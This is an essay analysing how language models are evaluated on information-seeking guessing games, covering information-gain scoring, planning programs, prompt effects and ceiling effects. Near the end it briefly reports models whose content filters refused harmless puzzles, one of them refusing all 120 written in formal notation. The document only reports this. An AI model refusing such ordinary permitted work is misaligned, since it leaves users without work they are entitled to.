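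An evaluator can also keep the list from the guesser and use it only for scoring. Huang and colleagues do this in their version of Twenty Questions. They divide each question's expected information gain by the remaining uncertainty, because later questions have less uncertainty to remove. A question with an expected gain of 1 bit scores 0.2 when 5 bits remain and 0.5 when 2 bits remain. They also measure the share of probability on candidates for which the question has no clear yes or no answer, which helps identify questions that sound sensible but are too vague to divide the possibilities.

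Hutson and colleagues could have scored their closed questions in a similar way, since they knew all 858 objects even though the guesser did not. A bare "No" would have been easy to score because the program would have had both the question and the answer. But asking whether the object was an animal, though sensible, would have scored zero because the list contains only human-made things.

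## Telling good questions from good use of the answers

A guesser can lose because its questions gained little information or because it made poor use of the information it had. A candidate list that only the scorer sees helps distinguish these causes. If the answers have ruled out every candidate but one and the guesser still doesn't name it, better questions would not have helped.

### Forty cities the guesser can't see

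In Guess My City, a game by Pedrozo and colleagues, the guesser must identify one of 40 cities, which takes 5.32 bits of information. A separate model crosses off cities after each answer, even when the guesser can't see the list, so the researchers can always measure how much of that information the guesser has gained. They also compare models with and without reasoning, meaning a chain of thought written out before each question. Each model plays 120 games per condition.

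| Guesser | Reasoning | Games won, list shown | Games won, list hidden | Bits gained, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | No | 100% | 10% | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 93% | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 8% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 94% | 5.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 100% | 81% | 5.21 |

Without reasoning or the list, the two Qwen models won about equally few games, but they failed in different ways. Qwen3-30B fell 1.51 bits short on average, and in a typical lost game about three cities were still possible. Qwen3-8B fell only 0.37 bits short. Since a game with even two cities left is a full bit short, at least 62% of its games must have ended with a single city on the list. It won 8%. In more than half of its games, then, the answers had singled out one city and the model never named it. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

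The hidden list somewhat exaggerates how much the guesser could have worked out. Suppose Bangkok is the only Thai city on the list. Once the guesser learns that the target is in Thailand, the scorer has one city left, but the guesser doesn't know the list and may still consider Chiang Mai. The model that crosses off cities could also have removed the right one by mistake. Neither problem explains the whole result, because Qwen3-8B won 94% of its hidden-list games with reasoning switched on.

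The instructions may explain part of it. Pedrozo and colleagues tell the guesser to "avoid questions that reveal the specific target", yet the game ends only when the guesser says the city's name. A model that takes this literally could narrow the list to one city and then keep asking about its region until the turns run out. Llama won 81% of its games without reasoning, so a model doesn't always need reasoning to name the city. Rerunning the games without that instruction would show how much it matters.

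### Questions considered but not asked

Reasoning models often write down several possible questions before they ask one. Pedrozo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these candidate questions from the reasoning, then calculated how much information each would have provided.

| Guesser | List | Questions considered per turn | Turns on which it asked the best one | Gain of the question asked | Gain of the best one |
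|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Shown | 5.9 | 26% | 0.77 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Qwen3-30B | Hidden | 7.6 | 25% | 0.43 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | Shown | 5.1 | 36% | 0.66 bits | 1.11 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 9.7 | 19% | 0.41 bits | 0.94 bits |

The comparison exaggerates how badly the models choose among their own candidate questions. Two of the averages in the last column are above 1 bit, the most information a yes/no question can be expected to yield before it is answered. The researchers must therefore have compared the questions by the information each would actually have yielded, given the target. By that measure, a lucky direct guess beats a question that splits the list in half, even though the guesser couldn't have known the guess was right.

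A model that picked at random among its own questions would have chosen the best one on roughly 10% to 20% of turns. The actual models chose it about one and a half to two times as often. Comparing the questions by expected information gain, which averages over the possible answers, would be a fairer test of the models' judgment.

### A hidden list for Twenty Questions

The MT-InfoSeek version of Twenty Questions has much more varied targets than Guess My City, and many questions about them have no clear answer. Huang and colleagues score its questions after the game. For the 111 common targets, the scorer's list of candidates contains 405 animals, places, foods and objects. For each question, a language model labels the truthful answer for every candidate as yes, no or unclear.

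All candidates start with equal probability. After each answer, the scorer multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the answer, by 0.50 if its label is unclear, and by 0.02 if its label contradicts the answer. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, two labeled yes, one unclear and one no. If the oracle says yes, their probabilities become 39.5%, 39.5%, 20.2% and 0.8%. A candidate that contradicts an answer becomes unlikely, but later answers can raise its probability again, so one mistake by the oracle doesn't eliminate the target.

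The main score, normalized expected information gain (nEIG), is the share of the remaining uncertainty that a question is expected to remove. Dividing by the remaining uncertainty makes early and late questions easier to compare, but late questions still tend to score higher. With eight equally likely candidates, three questions that each halve the list gain 1 bit each and score 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00. A guesser that narrows the list quickly will score higher on its later questions, even if those questions split the candidates no better. The score is most reliable for comparing two questions at the same point in the same game.

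Huang and colleagues tested the score in that situation. They took 200 points from games with the common targets, all between turns 2 and 8, and had two models each write the next question. An annotator saw the candidates, the conversation and both questions, but not the target, the scores or the models' names. The annotator then chose the question they thought would narrow the list more. This choice agreed with the score in 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5%), compared with 50% by chance. When the annotator was most confident, agreement rose to 86.5%. The test used only one annotator and didn't cover the later turns, where guessers have the most trouble.

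The table sets this score beside the success rates given earlier for games in which GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

| Guesser | Common targets, success | Common targets, nEIG | Objects, success | Objects, nEIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 0.205 | 42.0% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 0.177 | 33.0% | 0.205 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 0.203 | 38.0% | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 27.9% | 0.167 | 26.5% | 0.161 |
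| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 22.5% | 0.156 | 13.5% | 0.156 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 0.156 | 11.0% | 0.164 |

Models with more informative questions generally won more often. The correlation across the six models is 0.87 for the common targets and 0.81 for the objects. With Qwen3-30B as the oracle, it drops to 0.45 and 0.65. (These correlations come from the published averages and are not in the paper, and six models are too few to estimate them well.)

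Models with higher scores did not always win more often. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had almost the same score on the common targets, but GPT-5 won 13 more of the 111 games. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than GPT-5-mini on the common targets but won more often, and scored higher on the objects but won less often. Each of these differences in success could be due to chance, so the table alone is weak evidence that the models differ in how well they use the answers.

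### One dialogue, several guessers

A stronger test is to give several models the same finished dialogue and ask each to name the target. None of them chose the questions, so any difference in their results must come from how they use the answers. Huang and colleagues found that stronger models identified the target more reliably in this test. Some of the original losses were therefore not caused by poor questions, because another model could identify the target from the same dialogue.

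Earlier, Zhang and colleagues let a different model take only the last turn of a finished game. Their results also showed the value of the reverse comparison, in which one model makes the final guess from different models' dialogues. This holds the use of the answers constant and tests the questions. Ideally, every model would finish every other model's games. A model might do best with its own dialogues, because its questions reflect the associations it would use to guess.

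Another way to separate the two abilities is to give the model all the information instead of making it ask, as Huang and colleagues do with their logic problems about a person called Alice. On problems with three missing facts, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B answered 97.6% correctly when it was given those facts. When it had to ask for them, it obtained enough information in only 27.5% of games, though it still answered 61.8% correctly. The answer is always true or false, so a model that had enough information in 27.5% of games and guessed in the rest would be right about 64% of the time. Qwen3-30B could draw the conclusion but usually didn't ask for the facts it needed, whereas Qwen3-8B in Guess My City got nearly all the information and still lost.

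Part of the problem was that the model stopped asking questions too soon. When Huang and colleagues rejected any answer it gave before asking three questions, the share of games with enough information rose from 27.5% to 53.2%. The model still chose its own questions, so it evidently could have found more of the missing facts. GPT-5-mini, which already obtained enough information in 85.8% of games, showed no clear improvement. The rule does give the model a hint, because it can infer from a rejected answer that it doesn't yet know enough.

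### Why uncertainty stops falling

In Twenty Questions, the uncertainty over the scorer's list falls quickly at first and then levels off for most models. In games with the common targets, the uncertainty left at the end was equivalent to about three or four equally likely candidates for GPT-5 and three to six for the larger Qwen model. These ranges allow for the published figures being in either bits or nats. Both models had ruled out most of the 405 candidates on the list but often couldn't narrow it to one.

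Early questions can use broad categories. Asking whether the target is alive separates hundreds of candidates, and the answer is clear for nearly all of them. The candidates left after several such questions resemble one another. To tell a mug from a cup, the guesser might ask whether people use the target for hot drinks, but the truthful answer for both is something like "often". Huang and colleagues measured the share of probability on candidates for which a question had no clear answer, and for most models this share rose as the game went on.

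Unclear answers can be useful. Several of the stronger models received many of them and still did well, perhaps because "Partially" is a clue.

The researchers also examined lost games by the small Qwen3-4B, whose questions scored better than its low win rate would suggest. In one game, the model reached the right group of candidates but couldn't separate the target from its neighbors. In another, it kept asking about material and origin although the replies were unclear, and drifted to the wrong object. In a third, it established that the target was some kind of bear but later returned to candidates that didn't fit. In a fourth, it asked about materials and chemistry when it needed to ask what the object was for, and its final guess made no sense. Only the third game is plainly a failure to use the answers, since the other three involve the choice of questions at least as much.

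Some of the leveling off may come from the measurement. Easy games end early, so the averages for later turns come increasingly from hard games. The object list also contains only 188 candidates for 200 targets, so at least 12 targets are missing. In games with those targets, a fall in uncertainty means only that the scorer has become more confident in a wrong candidate.

### Letting a program choose the question

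If a model's questions could be better, a program that chooses among the model's own ideas should improve its results. Choudhury and colleagues built such a program, BED-LLM, for a game of Twenty Questions in which neither the model nor the program has a candidate list. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model proposes batches of possible targets, with instructions to make them varied. The program removes duplicates and any target that conflicts with an earlier answer, keeps those from the previous turn that still fit, and treats all that remain as equally likely.
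2. The model writes several possible questions that should divide these targets roughly evenly.
3. For every question and every possible target, the model estimates the probability of each answer.
4. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.
5. It adds the answer to the conversation.

If only one possible target remains, the program guesses it. The calculation in the fourth step is

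EIG = H(predicted answer) − average H(answer if the target were known)

The first term measures how uncertain the answer is now. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the guesser knew the target. The result equals the average fall in uncertainty about the target. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game about famous people. "Is this person European?" has an uncertain answer (0.97 bits), but the answer is fairly clear for any particular person (0.17 bits), so the question should gain 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is also uncertain (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is would barely reduce that uncertainty (to 0.88 bits), so the question should gain only 0.01 bits.

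The table gives success rates for two of the six models tested, with 100 targets in each row. In one comparison, the model chooses from the same kind of questions by its own judgment instead of by calculation. Another uses the full calculation but skips the check against earlier answers.

| Model and targets | Plain prompting | Model picks the question | No check against earlier answers | BED-LLM |
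|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, animals | 45% | 70% | 25% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, celebrities | 45% | 50% | 52% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, things | 34% | 42% | 19% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, animals | 40% | 54% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, celebrities | 33% | 37% | 27% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, things | 34% | 34% | 15% | 55% |

Across all six models and three sets of targets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The improvement remained when a different model answered the questions. The model itself proposed the targets, wrote the questions and estimated the answers, so BED-LLM supplied no new facts. The model already had the information needed to play much better than it did with plain prompting.

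Some of the improvement comes from BED-LLM taking its final guess from the checked list of targets, rather than from better questions. The clearest evidence about the questions comes from comparing BED-LLM with a version that lets the model pick which question to ask. Both versions check the possible targets and generate questions in the same way, but choosing the question by calculating the gain raised success by 18 to 36 points in these six rows. This suggests that the models could write good questions but were poor at picking the best one.

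The check against earlier answers mattered even more. Without it, the success rate fell below that of plain prompting in five of the six rows. Expected gain is calculated from a list of possible targets, so it is misleading when the list includes targets that earlier answers ruled out. If half of the listed targets are women after the oracle has said that the target is a man, "Is it a woman?" gets a perfect score even though the answer is already known.

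### When better questions barely help

Grand and colleagues separated the two abilities by planning them independently in Collaborative Battleship, their version of the board game. The guesser must find four ships on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn it either asks a yes/no question or shoots at a square, up to a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

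The program has the guesser suggest up to ten questions. A language model turns each into a short piece of code, which the program runs on many possible boards to see how often the answer would be yes. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question and brought it to as much as 94.2% of the 0.53-bit maximum that the researchers' assumed error rate allows. It also nearly eliminated questions with no expected gain, which had made up 18.5% of the questions from Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o.

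Yet the two models' game scores rose by only 0.021 to 0.026. They had better information but still chose poor squares to shoot at. When the program also calculated where to shoot and whether to ask or shoot, Llama 4 Scout's score went from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. Both then outscored GPT-5 playing alone (0.716). The researchers found a similar benefit in Guess Who?, where the guesser identifies a character from features such as clothing and facial hair. Planning both the questions and the moves raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.7% to 90.0%.

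These results fit with those from BED-LLM, where the calculation helped a great deal because the program also kept track of what the answers had ruled out. In Battleship, better questions helped little until the choice of shots also took into account what the answers had ruled out. A designer who improves only the questions and sees no increase in wins therefore can't conclude that the original questions were good.

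The size of the improvement also depends on the model. GPT-5 didn't benefit significantly when the program chose its questions or shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something similar in its own reasoning. The large improvements with BED-LLM may not carry over to current models, because they were measured on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are old by late 2026.

### Training a model to ask

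Planning at every turn is slow and takes a lot of computation, because the program has to query the model about many combinations of questions and targets. The alternative is to train the model to ask informative questions directly, as Mazzaccara and colleagues did with Llama 2 7B. Two papers from 2026, *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* and *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, are named for this idea. Amortizing here means doing the computation for planning in advance, during training, instead of in every game.

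A reward for winning is a crude training signal because it doesn't identify which of twenty questions helped. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, also from 2026, is about how to divide the credit among many turns. Pedrozo and colleagues propose rewarding each question for its information gain, which a scorer with a hidden list could calculate after every answer.

Their own results include one model with related training, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on language games. With the list hidden, it gained 0.40 bits per turn and won 78% of its games, while the ordinary version gained 0.35 bits per turn and won 81%. Both differences are small. As in Battleship, a little more information per question didn't produce more wins.

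Rewarding information gain could also teach the wrong habits. A model trained on lists might learn to ask about the first letter of a name. A reward for gain alone also does not reward the guesser for naming the target once only one candidate is left, which is where Qwen3-8B failed. A designer would need to reward winning as well, and could then use finished dialogues to check whether training had improved the questions, the guesses or both.

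### Games with free-form answers

These methods all rely on questions with a small, fixed set of answers. A game like GuessingGame, where the oracle can reply with a sentence, adds two difficulties.

A program has to group the possible answers before it can calculate a question's expected gain. Suppose there are eight possible objects, four wooden and four metal, and the guesser asks what the object is made of. If the program groups the replies into "wood" and "metal", the question should gain 1 bit. If it treats eight differently worded replies as eight different answers, the same question seems to gain 3 bits, enough to identify the object. Groups that are too broad make the gain look too small. For example, "solid oak" suggests a table more than chopsticks, but that information is lost if the reply is counted only as "wood". Arnould and colleagues' planner had this kind of trouble when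 its guesser had to write answers that didn't overlap.

In theory, the formula used in BED-LLM corrects for differences in wording, because it subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the target is known. But this requires a sensible probability for every sentence the oracle might write. Choudhury and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only multiple-choice questions, of which yes/no questions are the simplest kind. They advise measuring uncertainty over the answers or the targets, whichever is simpler. In GuessingGame, the target is a single word and the answer may be a sentence, so this advice favors the targets. But that version did much worse in BED-LLM's Twenty Questions games, where with GPT-4o it found 70% of the animals and 26% of the things, compared with 93% and 64% for the standard version.

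The other difficulty is that the model's list of possible targets may not contain the real one, in which case the program may spend several turns distinguishing between wrong objects. General words such as "container" are especially likely to be missing, because a model will probably propose more specific objects first. This may be why BED-LLM had its lowest success rates on the "things" set, the one closest to GuessingGame's objects, though other features of that set could also explain the result.

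Scoring a finished free-form game is easier than planning one because the scorer has the oracle's actual reply and doesn't have to group the replies the oracle might have given. A language model could judge whether each of the 858 objects fits the reply, and the scorer could update the probabilities as Huang and colleagues do. For an average game that Llama won in the forced-open condition, this would take about 7,000 judgments.

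Exchanging dialogues doesn't require a list. A researcher could give one fixed model the finished dialogues from GuessingGame's standard and forced-open conditions, with the final guesses removed, and ask it to name each object. If the model did much better with the forced-open dialogues, they must have contained more usable information. If it did about equally well with both, the forced-open guesser's advantage would come from how that guesser used the answers.

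## What a score does and does not show about capability

The standard and forced-open conditions put the three models in GuessingGame in a different order.

| Setting | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 74.1% | GPT-4o, 64.1% | Llama 3.3 70B, 39.4% |
| Forced-open | GPT-4o, 98.5% | Llama 3.3 70B, 97.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 87.3% |
| Forced-open with repeat limit | Llama 3.3 70B, 98.1% | GPT-4o, 97.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 97.7% |

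Under the forced-open rule, which tells models to ask open-ended questions, Gemini falls from first place to last, and Llama goes from 25 points behind GPT-4o to within one point of it, a difference that could be chance. The rule contained no facts about objects, so each model had the same knowledge in both conditions. The standard score therefore depends partly on the kind of question a model asks when it isn't told which kind to use. Llama could identify nearly every object from full answers, but without the rule it rarely asked the questions that produced them.

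The forced-open score also depends on more than ability. Gemini was told to ask open-ended questions but did so only a quarter of the time, so its score partly reflects how far it followed the instruction.

Hutson and colleagues say the change in order shows the difference between capability and behavior and is not a flaw. They say a weaker model can match or beat a stronger one if someone prompts it to ask better questions. On this view, the gap between a model's two scores (58 points for Llama, 34 for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini) is itself a finding. This is a good reply as long as readers see both scores, because anyone who saw only Llama's 39.4% would badly underestimate the model. But the size of the gap depends on which instruction the researchers try. Gemini's gap grows from 13 points to 24 with the repeat limit, and some other instruction might have raised its forced-open score without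 that limit.

### When default behavior matters

Which score is more useful depends on what it will be used for. Someone who types a vague request into a chatbot won't add a paragraph about open-ended questions, so an ability that the model doesn't use by default doesn't help them. A company that builds a tutoring program writes the instructions itself and can try several, so it needs to know how well the model does with the best of them. Anyone who wants to rule out that a model could draw information out of people also needs to know this, because a low default score doesn't show that the ability is missing.

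To estimate the best score fairly, a researcher should choose the instruction on one set of objects and test it on another. Otherwise, an instruction that scored well on the first set by chance would look better than it is.

Even the standard condition doesn't quite show default behavior, because the prompt includes instructions that an ordinary user wouldn't give: that the model is playing a guessing game and has to ask questions. The result shows what kind of question the model asks when instructed to ask, but not whether it would ask without the instruction.

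Instructions also changed how models ranked in AFFORDANCE20Q, where the guesser asks closed questions to work out which of eight things a hidden object can do. Jiang and colleagues expanded the guesser's instructions with rules about the physical properties that various actions require. All eight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters improved, by 4 to 15 points, while most of the stronger models got worse. Without the rules, GPT-5 won 35.5% of its games and Google's Gemma 3 12B won 27.4%. With the rules, they were about level, at 32.4% and 33.7%.

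The rules contained information, some of it misleading, so this isn't a clean test of habit. They covered the right answer in only about two thirds of the games. In those games they raised success by 17.7 points on average, and in the rest they lowered it by 25.0. Even so, which model appears to reason better about objects depends on which set of instructions the models were given.

### Scores near the ceiling

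When Hutson and colleagues combined the forced-open rule with the repeat limit, Llama lost 16 of its 858 games, GPT-4o 19 and Gemini 20. The success rate shows that all three models play well under these rules, but the differences are too small to rank them. Even a model that won every game would lead by only about two percentage points.

The number of questions still separates the models to some extent. In the same games, GPT-4o's wins took 6.9 questions on average, Llama's 7.7 and Gemini's 8.9. This average counts only wins, but it is fairer than usual because it leaves out very few games. It also has little room to improve, since any guesser needs a few questions before it can name the object. The two authors who played the game averaged 7.0.

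A shorter turn limit would spread the scores out. Evaluators could apply one to the finished games by counting only wins up to turn 6 or 8. Less familiar objects or shorter answers would also make the game harder.

All three models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, and no GuessingGame results for newer models seem to have been published. Newer models have played closed-question games, where scores are still far from the ceiling. In Huang and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, GPT-5 found 54.1% of the common targets, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led AFFORDANCE20Q with 45.9%. The ceiling effect in GuessingGame thus comes from its forced-open rules and full answers, not from guessing games in general. These results don't show how newer models would do in GuessingGame's standard condition, where scores depend a lot on how often a model happens to ask open-ended questions.

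### Prior knowledge and good first guesses

A model can also score well because it needs little information to guess right. In MediQ, a medical test, the model starts with a few facts about a patient and may ask for more before it answers a multiple-choice question. When Huang and colleagues gave the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B only the opening facts and told it to answer without asking anything, it was right 69%, 60% and 58% of the time on the test's three sets of questions. With all the facts, it was right 91%, 88% and 86% of the time.

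Questions could therefore add only 22 to 28 points for this model. One could rescale its score to show how much of that possible improvement it achieved:

(score − score without questions) / (score with all the facts − score without questions)

On the last set, a score of 75% would mean that the model had achieved 61% of the possible improvement, and a score of 65% would mean 25%. The two scores look fairly close, but the questions in the first case helped more than twice as much. (This rescaling is not in the paper.)

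AFFORDANCE20Q has a similar upper reference point. When Jiang and colleagues told models the object's name and asked them to choose among the eight actions without asking questions, success rates ranged from 54.6% to 75.6%, far above the same models' rates when they had to ask questions in the same games. Even perfect questions would probably not have brought the models to 100%.

In GuessingGame, unlike in MediQ, a model can rarely win without asking a question, because it starts with no facts and each of the 858 objects is the target equally often. The weakness is that the targets are everyday objects with typical uses, so a model that knows them well may need only a few stock questions, like those in the abacus game.

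One can test whether a model benefits from adapting its questions to the answers by comparing it with a program that always asks the same questions. Jiang and colleagues built such a program for AFFORDANCE20Q. It asks the 20 questions that language models asked most often, in a fixed order, and then draws an action at random, favoring those that fit the answers better. It won an average of 24.8% of its games over five runs. The eight small models won between 14.9% and 27.4%, and GPT-5-mini won 22.8%, so being able to adapt their questions gave these models little or no advantage over a fixed list.

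Hutson and colleagues report no such baseline. For GuessingGame, the program would ask about material, function, location, size and so on, and Llama would guess the object from the answers. If Llama won nearly as often this way as in its own forced-open games, the 97.4% would mostly reflect knowledge of objects and skill at inferring one from a description. If it won much less often, Llama must have been choosing useful follow-up questions in its own games.

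Huang and colleagues control for favorite guesses by playing several games from the same starting facts, each with a different target. In their example, the target is an animal that can swim, which might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model that always guesses "dolphin" wins only one of the four games. To win all four, it has to ask about features that distinguish the animals, such as gills or feathers. GuessingGame could do the same by giving the guesser two starting facts, such as that the object is metal and belongs in a kitchen, and playing one game for each object that fits. The guesser would also have to distinguish between similar objects, which is where models in Twenty Questions had the most trouble.

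An average can also hide large differences between targets. In AFFORDANCE20Q, success ranged from 3.1% to 56.0% depending on the action. Models did well with conducting heat (55.2%), which they could infer from the object being metal, and badly with sinking in water (3.8%), which depends on both material and shape. Hutson and colleagues publish no results by object, so readers can't tell whether the lost games involved rare objects, objects with vague names like "container", or neither. Comparing each object's results with how often its name appears in ordinary text would be an easy first check.

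A model's performance may also depend on where an object is familiar. The corpus started from a database of English words, so a high score is poor evidence of how well the model can guess tools and clothing known mainly by non-English names.

### Questions that cost something

In GuessingGame, questions are free until the turns run out. Outside the game, a question takes up someone's time, and a model that asks fifty of them will lose its user long before it finds the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, treat each question as a purchase. They calculate how much an answer would improve the final decision and subtract the cost c of asking:

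net value = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now − c

If no question has a positive net value, the model stops asking and acts.

Suppose a guesser has four equally likely animals left, and a correct guess is worth 1 point. Guessing now is worth 0.25 points on average. A question that halves the list raises this to 0.5, so its answer is worth 0.25. If the four possibilities are diseases and a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points, the same kind of question is worth 2.5. Both questions gain exactly 1 bit. At a cost of 0.5 points per question, the model should guess the animal immediately but ask about the disease. (The example is invented, but Dong and colleagues also value a correct animal at 1 and a correct diagnosis at 10.)

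The researchers compared this rule with several others, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The tasks were playing a guessing game with animals and diseases, choosing flights, and shopping online from vague requests. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had been tuned by hand and it needed no tuning. One weakness is that it relies on the model's estimates of how likely each possibility is. Another is that it looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a follow-up.

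A small penalty for each question would change how GuessingGame's results look. If a win earns 1 point and each question loses 0.01, the average score per game in the standard condition is 0.49 for Gemini, 0.33 for GPT-4o and almost exactly zero for Llama, which wins 39.4% of its games but asks an average of 39.5 questions per game. These figures are not in either paper, and they count lost games as 50 turns. A guesser told about the penalty would presumably give up earlier, so the figures describe the games as played, not what Llama could achieve.

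In practice, questions also differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk. Huang and colleagues concede that their test ignores these differences. A doctor can ask where it hurts before ordering a biopsy, even if the biopsy would provide more bits of information, but a count of turns treats the two as equal.

### Information worth having

In a guessing game, a fact is worth knowing if it helps to name the target, but many real conversations have no target. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate about moving to another city or about preferring coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter. The recruiter also can't list in advance everything worth finding out. If the candidate mentions having worked at NASA, the recruiter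 has a new set of questions to ask.

De Lima and Yang tested whether language models agree on what is worth pursuing. They asked 11 open models whether each of 142 short arguments from debates provided information worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. A model's score was the probability it gave to "Yes". The correlation between two models' scores was between 0.20 and 0.60 for most pairs, and never above 0.22 for pairs that included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

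The models agreed on clear cases. All 11 gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when the topic was whether to adopt one. But when the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, three models scored the same argument at least 0.97 and all three Qwen models scored it 0.00. Nobody established which judgments were right, so the experiment shows that the models disagree but not which ones are wrong. The models also judged statements rather than asking people questions. Still, if models differ this much about what is worth knowing, a test in which the target determines what is worth knowing can't show which model a recruiter or journalist should use.

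The oracle is also unusually easy to question because the game gives it no reason to hide anything, whereas people sometimes have one. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a murder mystery in which the model plays a detective and another model plays the suspects, who may mislead the detective and never confess. A model that believed every answer would usually do fine in GuessingGame but badly as the detective.

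### Noticing that something is missing

In a guessing game, the instructions state that the model lacks the answer and has to ask questions. Users rarely make this so clear. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a user asks to book a flight to London without mentioning a budget or preferred departure time. A model can fill in both with plausible guesses without detecting that it has guessed.

Huang and colleagues tested part of this ability with logic problems that lacked between one and four of the facts needed to solve them. The models had to say how many were missing, and "none" and "not sure" were among the options. They chose "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, so they nearly always noticed that something was missing. This result may overstate their ability, because asking how many facts are missing strongly hints that some are. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated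 the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were, and telling the models the number helped only a little.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gives a model a story that contains a puzzle but doesn't state the question, so the model must work out what to answer. Scores for 25 leading models ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100. The models differed much less in how well they reconstructed the facts of the story, where the best score was 1.6 times the worst. The second-best model at recovering facts ranked fourteenth at finding and solving the puzzle, and the best model at finding and solving the puzzle was not among the top five at recovering facts. A ranking of models by how well they gather facts can therefore be a poor guide to how well they identify the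 question those facts help answer.

Eisner also found that content filters stopped some models from attempting puzzles. One model refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted some written as prose. Counting refusals as failures would have measured the filter, much as GuessingGame's standard condition partly measures a preference for closed questions.

### A research idea as the target

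In RE-SEARCH, the game by Gao and colleagues, the model has to guess the main idea of a research paper instead of an everyday object. It sees the problem the paper addresses and can ask 100 yes/no questions. After every ten questions, it writes its best guess, and three other models rate the guess from 1 to 10. A partly correct idea therefore earns some credit, whereas GuessingGame scores "thermos" and "bicycle" as equally wrong when the target is "container".

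The first ten questions raised the ratings by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next twenty added only 0.2 to 0.8. After that, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only one of the six models that kept improving steadily. Gao and colleagues tested how much a good start matters for four of the models. They took the best and worst of each model's three games about each paper, cut both off after question 30, and had the model finish each one three more times. The better start was still ahead at question 100 for 73% to 79% of the papers. The final rating therefore depends heavily on the first 30 questions, and most models are unlikely to recover from a poor start even with a high turn limit.

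Differences in knowledge explained little of GPT-5.4's lead over the weaker gpt-oss-120B. Before the game, Gao and colleagues asked both models to list 30 possible solutions to each of 100 research problems. GPT-5.4 led by 2.54 points across all 100 problems and by 2.28 on the 24 where both models had listed the right idea, so the lead shrank by only about a tenth. With 24 problems this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that having thought of the answer beforehand isn't enough to find it by asking questions.

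Having good questions to choose from made more difference. In another experiment, four models each proposed a question at every turn, and one of them picked which to ask. The table shows the ratings after 30 questions with gpt-oss-120B as the guesser, and includes picking at random for comparison.

| Source of the proposed questions | Who picks | Rating after 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, one per turn | No choice | 4.16 |
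| gpt-oss-120B, four per turn | gpt-oss-120B | 4.57 |
| Four models, one each | Random choice | 4.43 |
| Four models, one each | gpt-oss-120B | 5.20 |

Which of the four models picked from the shared questions hardly mattered, since all of them ended between 5.19 and 5.34. The weaker models apparently recognized useful questions well enough but struggled to think of them. GPT-5.4 did 0.59 points worse with the shared questions than with its own, so it didn't always recognize its own proposal as the best.

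GuessingGame hardly tests this ability. Its targets are familiar objects that a model can easily think of, and in the forced-open condition the oracle supplies properties the guesser would otherwise have to come up with. A model that wins 98% of those games could still run out of ideas when nobody has described the target before.

RE-SEARCH shows that a single score can reveal little about what a model is doing wrong. The three weakest models ended with similar ratings, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 followed only about five separate lines of inquiry per game, while gpt-oss-120B started nearly 14. The stronger models followed seven or eight.

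### Evidence of transfer

Hutson and colleagues don't test whether models that score higher also ask better questions in teaching, diagnosis or other practical work. They suggest adapting the game, for example by making the target a disease and having the guesser ask about symptoms. Results with household objects might not predict how models do in that version.

A model's lead in GuessingGame doesn't reliably carry over to a similar game. GPT-4o beat Llama 3.3 70B by 25 points in the standard condition. In Choudhury and colleagues' game, which also has no list of candidates but allows only yes/no questions, each model found 34% of the everyday things with plain prompting. With 100 targets, a true difference of 25 points would be very unlikely to disappear by chance. The turn limit may explain some of the discrepancy, since Choudhury and colleagues stop at 20 turns and GPT-4o may have gained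 much of its lead in GuessingGame after the 20th. GPT-4o's advantage seems to depend on the game's rules.

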